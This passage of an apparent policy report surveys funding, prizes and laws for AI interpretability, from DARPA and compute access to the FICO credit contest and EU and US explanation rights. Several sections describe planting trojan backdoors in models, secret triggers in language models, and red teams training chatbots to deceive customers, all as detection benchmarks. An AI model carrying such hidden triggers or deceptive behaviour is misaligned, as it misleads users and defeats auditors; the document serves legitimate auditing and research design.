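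Private money is now at least as important as public money. Goodfire's $150 million funding round in February 2026 was about double what DARPA budgeted over the four years. But investors expect a return, so their money will mostly go to things customers will buy. Public funders and foundations can pay for research with no obvious customer, such as testing whether a popular method works.

### What followed the US AI Action Plan

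In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which calls for investment in interpretability. It recommends that DARPA lead a programme on interpretability, control and robustness in collaboration with the National Science Foundation and a centre for AI standards at the Department of Commerce. It also recommends events at which academics would test AI systems for transparency and security flaws. The plan itself did not provide any funding.

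DARPA's CLARA programme overlaps with part of this. DARPA (2026) allows each team up to $2 million for a feasibility study and, if DARPA chooses to continue, a proof of concept. About 3% of that limit is for incentive payments for taking part in hackathons, so a team can propose no more than $1.94 million for its other work.

CLARA aims to build systems whose conclusions people can check step by step, by combining machine learning with automated logical reasoning. In some ways it returns to rule-based systems like MYCIN. If it succeeds, it could be valuable in military or medical settings, where a system's decisions have to be justified. But it wouldn't show why an existing language model gave a particular answer, so it meets only part of the plan's recommendation on interpretability.

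### Computing power

A university researcher needs computing power as well as money to study a large language model. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and a typical high-end processor for AI research has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with 405 billion weights needs about 810 gigabytes, or at least 11 such processors, before storing any activations. Training a transcoder to make attribution graphs also requires a lot of storage.

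Some funders offer computing power directly. Schmidt Sciences lets applicants choose between money for computing and time on its own machines. Cloud companies often give researchers credits that can be spent only on that company's computers. Credits can cost the company much less than their face value if the machines would otherwise stand idle. Researchers may still be better off with cash, which they could spend on a cheaper supplier or on paying participants in a user study.

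The National Deep Inference Fabric, which David Bau leads at Northeastern University, spreads the cost by letting many researchers share one copy of a model. The National Science Foundation gave it $9 million. A researcher who wanted to repeat the Dallas experiment on a large open model would do the following:

1. Write a short program on an ordinary laptop that names a model, a prompt and a layer.
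2. Add an instruction for that layer, such as "save these activations" or "replace the pattern for Texas with the one for California".
3. Send the program to the shared computers, which already have the model loaded.
4. Receive the model's new answer and any activations the program asked for.

The laptop does not have to hold the model. Loading the model is the main expense, so dozens of people can share one copy and run small experiments for little more than the cost of keeping it running. The service is less suitable for training a large substitute model on billions of words, which would occupy the machines for a long time.

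### Access to the models themselves

The shared computers can only run models whose developers have released the weights. When a company releases a model's weights, it encourages interpretability research without funding it, because anyone can then examine the model, publish the results and let others repeat the work. Neuronpedia and the free software for tracing circuits depend entirely on such models.

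To find out why a model learned to treat two ideas as related, a researcher may need its training data and copies saved at different stages of training, as well as its final weights. Cammarata's account of how the "do it yourself" neuron developed is an explanation of this kind. All of this material is available for a few models, including OLMo, but most developers release only the final weights.

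Companies that keep their best models private could release small analog models instead. An analog would use the same design, kinds of data and training methods as the commercial model, but have far fewer weights. Outsiders could look for features that the two models are likely to share, and the company could check the findings on the commercial model and publish the results. Releasing an analog would reveal much less than releasing the commercial model, although rivals could still learn something about its design and training methods.

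Findings from the small analog might not carry over to the commercial model. The analog may lack the abilities that worry people most, such as planning a long deception. Larger models also tend to use many more neurons for each token, so a method that gives a readable result on the analog might give an unmanageable one on the commercial model. The analog would be more useful for developing methods than for certifying that the commercial model is safe. Unless the company agreed to run the final checks on the commercial model and report failures, it could also get credit for openness while outsiders studied a model that nobody uses.

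### Should interpretability be a priority?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued against giving priority to mechanistic interpretability in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour through its smallest parts and the connections between them.

They argue partly from its record. Over about a decade, researchers and companies put a lot of effort into heat maps, pictures of what individual neurons respond to, and sparse autoencoders. Each looked promising at first and then disappointed. Google DeepMind, for example, had recently given sparse autoencoders lower priority.

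They also argue that the goal may be impossible. A large model is a complex system, like the weather or a brain, whose behaviour comes from a vast number of small interactions. An explanation short enough for a person to understand has to leave nearly all of them out. If a few pages of rules could capture how a network recognises a face, programmers could have written them and wouldn't have needed the network.

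Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to work from the top down, as meteorologists do when they study storms without tracking every molecule. In an approach called representation engineering, researchers look for broad patterns of activation associated with a property such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. Hendrycks helped develop this approach, so he has a stake in the argument.

Complexity is a strong argument against promising a complete account of a large model, but a much weaker one against partial explanations. Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot is hiding a fee from a borrower doesn't need to understand how it conjugates verbs. The Dallas experiment explained only one route to one answer, but the explanation held up when the researchers tested it.

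The evidence has also changed since 2025. If the recent work on neurons holds up, some of the disappointment came from bad tools rather than the models themselves. Hendrycks and Hiscott could fairly reply that supporters have announced breakthroughs before, and that large models still use too many neurons at once for anyone to follow.

Another reply is that a reliable way of reading activations is becoming more valuable, because the cheaper alternative, reading what a model writes about its reasoning, is becoming less informative.

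The two sides are closer on funding than the essay's title suggests. Representation engineering and probes also depend on a model's activations, so their users need the same weights and computing power as people who trace circuits. Schmidt Sciences' call would pay for either approach as long as it beats the baseline. That seems better than choosing one approach in advance, at least for practical problems such as detecting deception. It would work badly for early research like the 2021 proposal that a model's MLP layers act as a memory, which had no practical task to be tested on. UKRI's small grants are better suited to such ideas, since a failed project would cost the funder at most £482,000.

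## Prizes and competitions

Prizes shift the cost of failure from funders to researchers. That makes them attractive to sponsors, but they suit only some kinds of research.

The sponsor of a prize has to be able to test whether anyone has reached the goal. A prize for "the best explanation" is risky because a false explanation can convince the judges. It is safer to offer a prize for finding a flaw that the sponsor has hidden in a model, because the sponsor can check each entry against the known flaw.

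Prizes are also most useful when many approaches might work and nobody knows which is best. If the best method is already clear, hiring one team to use it costs less. Entrants must be able to cover their own expenses if they lose. A university group can often spare a student for a summer, but few groups could risk two years of salaries.

### What a $1 million prize is worth to a team

Suppose a sponsor offers $1 million to the team that builds the best tool for finding hidden flaws in language models. Each team spends $200,000, all have the same chance, and one of them is sure to win. With *N* teams, the average result for each is:

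$1,000,000/*N* − $200,000

| Teams | Each team's chance of winning | Average winnings | Average gain or loss | Spending by all teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | $333,000 | $133,000 gain | $600,000 |
| 5 | 20% | $200,000 | None | $1 million |
| 10 | 10% | $100,000 | $100,000 loss | $2 million |

If five teams compete, they break even on average, although the four that don't win lose $200,000 each. Ten teams recover only half their costs on average. Teams recover less if the sponsor pays only when a tool meets a set standard. If there is a 50% chance that no tool meets it, even five teams recover only half their costs on average.

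A sponsor may get $2 million of work for a $1 million prize, but the teams need something else to make up the difference. They may hope for a better reputation or a tool they can sell, or they may have already done much of the work. A team that had spent $150,000 before the sponsor announced the prize might need only another $50,000 to finish, so in a field of ten it would gain $50,000 on average by entering. Prizes therefore tend to attract teams that have already invested in the work, and the sponsor may end up paying for results that those teams would have produced anyway.

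### FICO's credit challenge

FICO, the company behind many American credit scores, ran the first public competition in explainable machine learning. It announced the contest in December 2017 with Google and five universities. According to Quartz's *FICO is running a competition with Google*, FICO wrote that opaque algorithms "cannot meet regulatory requirements", so financial institutions couldn't adopt them. Quartz found it unclear whether the contest would offer a reward.

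For the 2018 contest, FICO supplied about 10,000 anonymised applications from real homeowners who wanted to borrow between $5,000 and $150,000 against the value of their homes. Each application came with 23 facts from the applicant's credit record, such as how many months ago they opened their oldest account. As *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) describes, teams had to predict whether the applicant would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years of opening the account.

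Teams also had to explain their model as a whole and its individual predictions. FICO wanted the predicted risk to move in only one direction as several inputs increased. For example, additional recent credit enquiries should never make an applicant look safer. The call for entries on Data Science Central asked teams to "tell the story of their model", which FICO's data scientists would judge.

The contest is often described as a test of explaining black boxes. According to the summary of a later article by Rudin and a co-author in We Count's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*, the goal was to create a complicated black box and explain it, and one team broke the rules by submitting an interpretable model. That team was from Duke University and included Rudin. But the call asked only for models with "both high accuracy and explainability", and the winning entry was also interpretable.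 The Duke team's own paper from the time, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018), says only that the guidelines asked for an explanation of the model and didn't necessarily ask for an interpretable one.

### Two ways to predict default

Chen and colleagues chose an interpretable model partly because each of the 23 inputs was already meaningful. They also worried about explanations that hold for one customer but not for another. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that she has too many open accounts, although the same model approved someone with just as many.

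Their model works like this:

1. It sorts the 23 inputs into ten groups. One group, for example, covers the length of the applicant's credit history.
2. It gives points for each input according to the range the value falls in. An "external risk estimate" (a summary score in which higher is better) of less than 63 adds 1.799 points.
3. It converts each group's points into a probability of default, as if that group were the only information available. For the applicant with the low risk estimate, this was 81.9%.
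4. It multiplies each group's probability by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a final probability.

In symbols, the last two steps are:

*rₖ* = *σ*(points in group *k*)

risk = *σ*(*b* + Σ *wₖrₖ*)

Here *rₖ* is the probability from group *k*, *wₖ* is its weight, *b* is a constant, and *σ* is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The weights can't be negative, so a higher risk in one group never lowers the final risk.

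Users could enter an applicant's details on a website and click on any group to see its calculations. One sample applicant had a 95.2% risk of default, mainly because of late payments and a short credit history. The website also showed patterns in the model's predictions. For instance, the model predicted a high risk for all 700 people in the data who had an external risk estimate of 63 or less and were using at least 73% of their credit limit.

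The team from IBM used a set of short rules instead. Its method, which *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (2018) describes, searches for the most accurate set of rules within a limit on complexity. Complexity is the number of rules plus the total number of conditions in them. AI Explainability 360, a free IBM toolkit, applies a simplified version to FICO's data and predicts default if either of these is true:

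- The external risk estimate is 75 or less, and the applicant has no more than 17 satisfactory credit accounts.
- The external risk estimate is 72 or less, and the applicant has more than 17 satisfactory accounts.

These two rules have two conditions each, so their complexity is 6. They were right for 69.7% of the applicants kept back for testing. The full method produces slightly longer and more accurate rules.

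### Why the less accurate model won

IBM won with an accuracy of 71.8%, New York University came second, and Duke received a separate recognition award. Duke's interpretable model reached 73.8% accuracy, compared with about 73% for the best black-box model.

The scoring rule explains much of this. FICO considered how useful an explanation was to a data scientist who knew the subject but couldn't see the model's prediction, and how long the explanation took to read. With rules like IBM's, a reader can look up two numbers and know what the model will predict. Duke's model has ten groups of inputs, each with its own arithmetic, so it takes longer to read even though every step is visible. FICO's description of the winning score doesn't mention accuracy, and Duke's two-point lead in accuracy evidently didn't make up for the extra reading time.

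Losing two percentage points of accuracy would mean about 200 more wrong predictions per 10,000 applications. A loan officer who reads explanations all day might accept that to save time, but a bank choosing a model it will use for years probably wouldn't, since its analysts can spend an afternoon on the arithmetic. The rule suited the loan officer better, although FICO's readers were data scientists.

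Hiding the prediction was a good idea, because readers couldn't just accept the model's prediction. If they had to work it out from the explanation, a false explanation would sometimes have led them to the wrong prediction. But FICO didn't explain in its announcement how it measured usefulness, so it is hard to know how often a false explanation would have lowered an entry's score. This didn't matter much for IBM's and Duke's entries, because the explanation was the model itself.

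The accuracy figures support Rudin's case for interpretable models on tabular data. Other researchers later trained a neural network that reached 74.75% accuracy on FICO's data, about one point higher than Duke's model. A black box may therefore have a small advantage, but the tests were not identical.

Chen and colleagues were unsure whether they had given FICO what it wanted, since a company that sells credit scores may prefer a secret formula. They thought their work might have served FICO's customers better than it served FICO. A contest can produce a useful result that its sponsor has little reason to adopt.

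### Four secret flaws in an image model

A 2024 competition for image models, run mainly from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used a more objective test. The organisers planted 16 flaws, called trojans, in a network that labels photographs. Each trojan made the network give a particular wrong label when a trigger appeared. For example, pasting a smiley-face emoji onto any photograph produced the label "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time, and redrawing a photograph in the texture of elephant skin produced "ice cream" every time.

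The most realistic trojans used ordinary objects as triggers. To plant one, for example, the organisers used a detector to find training images that contained a fork and changed their labels to "cicada". According to *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), they relabelled only about one image in 1,500 for each such trojan. The network learned to associate forks with cicadas, though a fork produced the wrong label only 30.8% of the time.

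The organisers published 12 of the trojans and kept the triggers of the other four secret. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* sets out two tasks:

- For $4,000, a team had to help other people recognise the 12 published triggers. It submitted ten pictures or captions for each one, and the organisers showed these to 100 people, who chose the trigger from eight options. Guessing would give 12.5% correct answers, and the record to beat was 49%.
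- For $1,000 per trojan, shared among everyone who got it right, a team had to name the four secret triggers. It could make only one guess for each and had to submit its code.

Yun and colleagues, mostly from a South Korean university, set a new record on the first task. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) lists the guesses for the second task in a table whose column headings give each secret trigger and the wrong label it caused.

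| Team | Spoon ("lawn mower") | Carrot ("drum") | Chair ("coho salmon") | Potted plant ("punching bag") | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot | 4 |
| Nicolson | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant | 4 |
| Moore and colleagues | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant | 3 |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree | 3 |
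| Nguyen | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves | 1 |

The prize-sharing rules made a perfect score on the secret trojans worth about $1,117 and Nguyen's single correct answer worth $200. The organisers also offered successful teams authorship of the final report, which was probably worth more to a young researcher than the money.

The two perfect scores came from very different methods. Yun and colleagues trained an image generator to produce patches that pushed the network towards the wrong label. Nicolson turned words such as "carrot" into directions in the network's activations, then measured how strongly each direction affected the score for "drum", without using any new pictures. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* had encouraged entrants to be inventive, and a grant committee that had to choose one approach in advance could easily have rejected either method.

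### Why hidden answers are a better test

Nguyen's wrong guesses best illustrate why a hidden answer is useful. Boxing gloves are a sensible explanation for the label "punching bag", and a barrel looks a bit like a drum. A judge choosing the most convincing explanation might well have preferred boxing gloves to a potted plant, but the organisers knew that boxing gloves were wrong because they had planted the trojan themselves.

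The first task also tested whether an explanation helped anyone other than its author, since a picture that only its author understood would not have helped the 100 participants. Together, the two tasks rewarded explanations for being true and understandable, without relying on how much people liked them.

The test was still easier than a real audit. Entrants knew that the network had trojans and apparently knew which wrong labels they caused. Both teams with perfect scores also compared the altered network with a normal one to separate the planted associations from ordinary ones. Someone auditing a commercial model for an unknown flaw may have no clean copy to compare it with. Casper and colleagues accept that many real faults won't resemble trojans and call the benchmark a basic sanity check. Even on planted flaws, the methods struggled with triggers that changed the style of the whole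 image.

Entrants can also find a hidden answer by studying the people who hid it. The trading firm Jane Street set a similar challenge with secret triggers in language models. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, written by one group of entrants, reports that understanding the creators "proved essential". One creator's published interests, which included two rock bands and research on sea slugs, gave the group vocabulary that helped identify the triggers. An organiser could prevent this by drawing triggers at random from a long list.

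### Martian's $1 million prize

Martian, a start-up that routes requests between language models, announced a $1 million interpretability prize in December 2025, focused on models that write code. Martian chose code because a program either passes its tests or doesn't, and researchers can follow what it does step by step. Writing code is also one of the main commercial uses of language models, so better tools would have buyers.

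Martian plans to judge work by how much progress it makes on four problems:

- Many explanations fit the examples that researchers studied but fail on others.
- Engineers rarely use interpretability tools because simpler methods often work better.
- Successful explanations usually cover only a narrow task.
- Detailed analysis takes too much labour to apply to the largest models.

The call emphasizes benchmarks with known answers. For example, a team might give a code-writing model a hidden tendency to introduce a security weakness, then test whether an interpretability tool finds it more often than a reviewer who reads only the code. It also calls for comparisons with ordinary methods and checks for side effects, as do Orgad and colleagues. Orgad was one of the call's reviewers.

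The prize is partly a grant programme, since the money can go to promising proposals as well as finished work, which makes it easier for poorer teams to enter. But Martian hasn't set a winning score, and its criteria can conflict. A nearly complete account of a tiny model might do well on the third problem and badly on the fourth, and the judges would have to decide which matters more. They could reward an explanation that only sounds impressive unless they hold entrants to the strict comparisons set out in the call.

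Applications closed on 1 February 2026. Martian doesn't appear to have named any winners yet.

### Schmidt Sciences' contest between two sides

Schmidt Sciences plans a competition on deception by language models, separate from the grants described in the previous section. Red teams would create the deceptive behaviour, and blue teams would try to detect it. According to Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability*, the blue teams would not know in advance what to look for, so they would have to show their tools work in practice.

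A red team might train a bank's chatbot to hide early repayment fees only from customers who mention moving house. A blue team that asked ordinary questions about loans would probably miss this. A tool that reads the chatbot's activations might detect a representation of the fees even when the chatbot denies that they exist.

Whether the contest can show this depends on details that Schmidt Sciences hasn't announced. Some of the models should be honest, or a blue team could get a perfect detection rate by calling every model deceptive. Some blue teams should work without access to the activations, to provide a baseline like the one in the grant programme. The red teams also have a reason to invent behaviour that is hard to find, so the contest could become a good test of deliberate sabotage but a poor one of deception that arises by accident in training.

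In February 2026, Schmidt Sciences still described the competition as a future event and listed no date or prize money. It does not seem to have published any results since.

### A Senate bill for government prizes

US Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire introduced S. 3336 on 3 December 2025. The bill would direct the Department of Homeland Security to run prize competitions on the interpretability of AI systems in commercial or other wide use, and on their robustness to hostile inputs.

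The summary on congress.wiki gives a budget of $10 million for fiscal years 2026 to 2030, or $2 million a year if spread evenly, to cover both fields and the cost of running the contests. The first competitions would have to begin within 270 days of the bill becoming law, and the department would have to report to Congress within 180 days after the first one ends. The bill only authorises the money, so Congress would have to provide it in a separate spending law.

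As of May 2026, the bill had made no recorded progress since its introduction. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

The department's choice of test would matter more than its budget. A competition that asked for the most understandable account of a popular chatbot would have a worse version of FICO's problem, because nobody knows the true account. The department could instead plant flaws in copies of openly available models, which would cost little and give it known answers to check entries against.

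### Objections to prizes, and better designs

Prizes can waste a lot of work. *K Prize round one closed; what's next* (Konwinski, 2025) reports that 616 teams entered the first round of Konwinski's $1 million prize for AI systems that write code. If each team had done $1,700 worth of work, their combined work would have been worth more than the prize. Some of that work is useful practice, but many teams probably tried the same ideas and learned nothing from one another.

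Publishing the losing entrants' methods recovers part of the value of their work. The image-model competition required all entrants to submit code, and its report describes four methods, including two that missed a secret trigger. Casper and colleagues note that combinations of methods tend to beat any single one, so even a losing method can be useful.

Another answer is to run the prize in stages. The ten teams from the earlier calculation might each spend only $40,000 on a first version. The sponsor would then pick the best three and pay each the $160,000 it needs to finish, leaving $520,000 for the winner.

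| | Single prize | Staged prize |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the sponsor | $1 million | $1 million |
| Total cost of all the work | $2 million | $880,000 |
| Most that a team can lose | $200,000 | $40,000 |
| Average result for each team | $100,000 loss | $12,000 gain |

The staged prize produces less work in total, but far less of it is wasted. The sponsor risks dropping the best idea early because its first version looks unimpressive. A small hidden test in the first stage would be a better guide than a presentation.

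The Longitude Prize on ALS, for AI research into the most common form of motor neurone disease, has a similar structure. According to the Packard Center's *Longitude Prize on ALS launches to award £7.5 million*, 20 teams were to receive £100,000 each in early 2026, and one will win £1 million at the end of the five-year contest.

A second objection is that prizes, like benchmarks, draw researchers towards whatever is easy to score. It is easier to plant a trojan than to define a good explanation of why a model is sycophantic, so contests are likely to produce many trojan detectors.

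The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, has tried to reward understanding separately. In June 2026, its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited entrants to improve the center's algorithms for estimating how neural networks with random weights behave. The later rounds have at least $100,000 in prizes. Most contestants could make progress by running a network many times and averaging the results, but the organisers prefer methods that calculate the answer from the weights. Their *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* therefore offer $10,000 in one phase and $20,000 in the next for the method that most improves understanding, and discourage finely tuned constants and opaque code written by language models. These prizes again depend on judges' impressions, but anyone can still compare the entrants' scores, so a persuasive write-up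 can't hide a method that doesn't work.

Prizes can also shut out teams with little money. The summary of S. 3336 warns that short deadlines and a focus on widely used commercial products could favour large companies. A team that must pay for its own computers and wait a year for a possible prize is at a disadvantage against a company that already has computers and money.

Small contests with free data avoid much of this. Two undergraduates, Steffen Holter and Oscar Gomez, developed New York University's entry to the FICO challenge over a summer with a professor, according to NYU's *Summer Undergraduate Research Students Score Big in the FICO Challenge*. The dataset they needed had 10,000 rows, which an ordinary laptop can handle.

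Research on language models costs more, so organisers may have to supply the models and the means to study them. The AIMO Interpretability Challenge, a 2026 contest on models that solve olympiad mathematics problems, is open to teams of any size and provides a ready-made environment with access to the models. Entries closed in October, and a workshop is scheduled for 11 December.

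## Laws and public purchasing that create demand for explanations

A law that makes lenders give reasons for refusing loans creates demand for explanations for as long as they refuse people loans, whereas a prize stops creating work once the sponsor has paid the winner. Lenders can comply by using an inherently interpretable model, by running a post-hoc method such as SHAP on an opaque one, or by having staff write the reasons. They are therefore potential customers for anyone who makes the first two options cheaper or better.

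However, the lender mainly needs to show that it complied, which may not require a true explanation. Suppose it can spend $50,000 a year on running a free tool, or $400,000 on a method that its staff have tested against the model and on real borrowers. If the fine for giving false reasons is $5 million, the better method is worth the extra $350,000 only if it lowers the yearly chance of a fine by at least seven percentage points. A regulator who only checks that every refused applicant received a letter would never notice false reasons, so the law would give the lender no reason to pay for accurate explanations, though it might still want them for debugging.

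### The Austrian phone contract

An Austrian case shows how poor an explanation an official may accept. A mobile phone company refused a customer, whom the courts call CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that seriously affect them. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the firm sent CK a score suggesting that her credit was very good and told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally.

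In October 2019, an Austrian court ruled that the firm had broken the GDPR. CK asked Vienna's city council to enforce the ruling, but the council concluded that the firm had already told her enough. The firm had told her nothing new since the ruling, and its explanation contradicted the decision it was meant to explain.

CK then went to a Vienna court, which asked an expert what the firm should disclose. The expert wanted CK to have:

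- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as her address and date of birth
- the mathematical formula
- the value that the firm gave her for each factor
- the ranges within which different people get the same value
- a list of scores that the firm calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the rest

The Vienna court referred the question to the Court of Justice, which chose a different standard in February 2025. A company must explain, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets this standard. The company must give this explanation even if its model is complex. The Court suggested that a company could tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which is the kind of counterfactual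 explanation Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017.

The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement, on paper. The Court also said Dun & Bradstreet had to explain any difference between the score it sent CK and the one that led to the refusal. But the Court didn't require companies to give people enough information to check an explanation themselves, as the expert's list would have done. A person in CK's position can check whether her data are correct, but she has to trust the company's account of how it used them unless an official tests it.

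Officials are in a good position to test whether explanations are faithful. Companies often say that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, and Austrian law generally let them withhold information on that ground. The Court ruled that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket exception. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. A regulator with access to the model could also test a counterfactual explanation by entering the changed data and checking whether the decision changes, which is one of the easiest tests of faithfulness to run.

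The ruling also favours some methods over others. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP scores can't reliably show whether raising an input would help an applicant. A SHAP tool may therefore be the wrong product for a company that wants to tell people what would have changed the result.

The Court doesn't decide the underlying dispute (press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025), so the case went back to Vienna more than five years after CK first won.

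### What a refused borrower can ask for

If a bank refuses a borrower a loan because an error in her records makes her look heavily indebted, she needs an explanation that leads her to the error. The table shows what the main laws offer her in December 2026.

| Law | Decisions it covers | What she can get | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU) | Decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone | How the lender or scoring firm actually used her data | In force |
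| Consumer Credit Directive (EU) | Credit checks that involve automated processing of personal data | An explanation, contact with a person and a review | Applies since 20 November, through national laws |
| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | Decisions based on a high-risk AI system, such as one for credit scoring | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Applies since 2 August, but the rules on which systems are high-risk start on 2 December 2027 |
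| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US) | Refusals of credit | The principal reasons | In force, without the earlier federal guidance on complex algorithms |

Under the GDPR, a person can use the right of access to see their data, including an incorrect debt figure, and the right to an explanation to learn how much that figure affected the decision. With the data alone, they might not know which entry to check.

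The bank could try to avoid the GDPR duty by having a loan officer approve each refusal, because the duty covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing". The Court of Justice limited this tactic in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the score itself counts as the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The duty may still not apply if the officer really weighs each case.

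The revised Consumer Credit Directive covers more cases because it applies whenever automated processing is involved in the decision. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), if a borrower asks, the bank must explain the logic and risks of the automated processing and how it affected the decision. She can also speak to a person, give her side and have the bank review its decision. For someone with an error in her file, the review may be more useful than the explanation. EU countries had until November 2025 to write the directive into national law, so the details depend on where she lives.

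### The delayed AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It would give a loan applicant limited detail about her data, but it also covers many other decisions, including hiring.

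She may not be able to use this right yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It didn't postpone Article 86, which took effect with most of the Act on 2 August 2026. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the rules that classify systems as high-risk now start on 2 December 2027. A bank could argue that its scoring model isn't legally high-risk until then, so Article 86 doesn't cover it.

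Banks welcomed the extra time (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). Enforcement was also behind schedule. The Future of Privacy Forum found that several countries still had not appointed authorities to supervise AI systems a year after the deadline.

Even after December 2027, the borrower's rights may depend on the age of the bank's model. The amended Act covers high-risk systems already in use before then only if their design changes significantly afterwards. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) A bank that keeps an opaque model from 2026 could therefore avoid Article 86, while a bank that replaces its model with an interpretable one would have to comply with all the high-risk rules. This gives companies a reason not to change their old systems, including those that are hardest to explain. The effect should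 be smaller in lending than elsewhere, because the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive apply to both old and new models.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

If the borrower lives in the United States, the lender must give her its principal reasons for refusing. Congress created this duty in the 1970s, long before lenders used neural networks. The notice may not help her correct the error, because a lender can in good faith omit the item most worth correcting, as the example from Shanklin and colleagues showed. In her case, that item would be the debt figure.

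The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, addressed opaque models in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), telling lenders that using a complex algorithm didn't excuse them from giving specific reasons. The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. A list by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars (2025) shows that it withdrew a 2023 circular at the same time. The 2023 circular covered the proper use of the bureau's sample forms, which are probably the cheapest way to write a notice.

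Neither withdrawal changed the law. The bureau withdrew 67 documents at once, and the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) points out that the bureau didn't dispute the content of any of them in its notice. The bureau's general policy was to stop issuing guidance, and it said it might reinstate some documents after a review. A lender that gives no reasons, or false ones, still breaks the law, but lenders now have less official warning that using an opaque model is no defence.

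In April 2026, the bureau also changed Regulation B, the detailed rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Financial Services Perspectives (2026) lists three main changes, none of which concerns notices of reasons, but one could reduce demand for explanations of a model's overall behaviour. Under the new rule, the Act doesn't make lenders liable for disparate impact, which means harming one group more than others through a policy that looks neutral. Lenders who feared such claims had a reason to check, for example, whether their model used postcodes as a stand-in for race. The change removes that reason, although other laws may still give them others.

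### Have these laws changed research or products?

The best evidence that these laws affect products comes from lending, where companies have given regulation as a reason for their work. FICO cited regulatory requirements when it launched its explainability contest, Experian and Equifax worked on clearer reasons for low scores, and a US bank proposed the procedure that Shanklin and colleagues examined. These examples show that the duty to give reasons influenced what some companies built, but not how much they would have built without it.

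The evidence that the GDPR increased academic research on explainability is weaker. The EU adopted the law in April 2016 and began to apply it in May 2018. LIME appeared in 2016, SHAP and Wachter and colleagues' proposal followed in 2017, and research on explainability then grew quickly. Wachter and colleagues were explicitly responding to the GDPR, but for the field as a whole, the evidence shows only that the law and the research arrived at about the same time. The growth may also have come from the spread of neural networks in the same years and from DARPA, which started paying 12 teams to work on explanations in 2017.

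No published study seems to have separated the laws' effect on papers, patents or credit products from these other causes. Researchers could compare similar products with and without a legal duty, such as credit scoring, which the AI Act's high-risk category covers, and fraud detection, which it doesn't. If yearly patents on explaining credit scores rose from 40 to 100 after the law, while those on explaining fraud alerts rose from 40 to 80, the law would account for about 20 of the 60 extra credit patents, assuming both would otherwise have grown equally. Researchers could also compare the letters that banks sent before and after November 2026, when the new Consumer Credit Directive starts to apply.

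More papers wouldn't necessarily mean better explanations. SmarterArticles describes a systematic review in which Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that research meant to connect explainable AI with the law mostly fails to do so. SmarterArticles also cites Łukasz Górski, a legal scholar who calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", and a German paper's argument that the most popular methods can't show whether a decision was wrong.

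The German criticism is partly unfair, because a faithful explanation of a bad decision only has to give the bad reason. But the Court of Justice wants explanations to help people contest decisions, and a chart of SHAP scores does little to help a borrower do that if it doesn't lead her to the mistake in her file. If the review is right, the law has made the topic popular with researchers without giving them much reason to answer the legal question.

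### Charging for opacity in a government contract

A government can also create demand as a customer. The Federation of American Scientists memo suggests that US agencies prefer interpretable systems, especially for high-stakes uses. When comparing bids, agencies would count poor understanding of a system's inner workings as a disadvantage.

Suppose an agency receives two bids for a system that assesses benefit claims. The opaque system costs $10.0 million and the more interpretable one costs $10.8 million. For the comparison only, the agency adds 10% to the price of the opaque system, bringing it to $11.0 million, so the interpretable system wins. The agency pays the winner $10.8 million, $800,000 more than the lower bid.

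A charge like this should reflect the likely harm from opacity. If the opaque system has an extra 2% chance of a hidden fault that would cost the agency $50 million, the expected loss is $1 million, which justifies a charge of 10%. The agency would struggle to estimate that chance, but ignoring it means assuming it is zero.

The memo describes a "gradient of interpretability", so the better system might also warrant a small charge. The result therefore depends on how the agency rates both bids.

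| Charge on the opaque system | Charge on the more interpretable system | Prices compared | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $10.0 million and $10.8 million | Opaque |
| 5% | None | $10.5 million and $10.8 million | Opaque |
| 10% | None | $11.0 million and $10.8 million | More interpretable |
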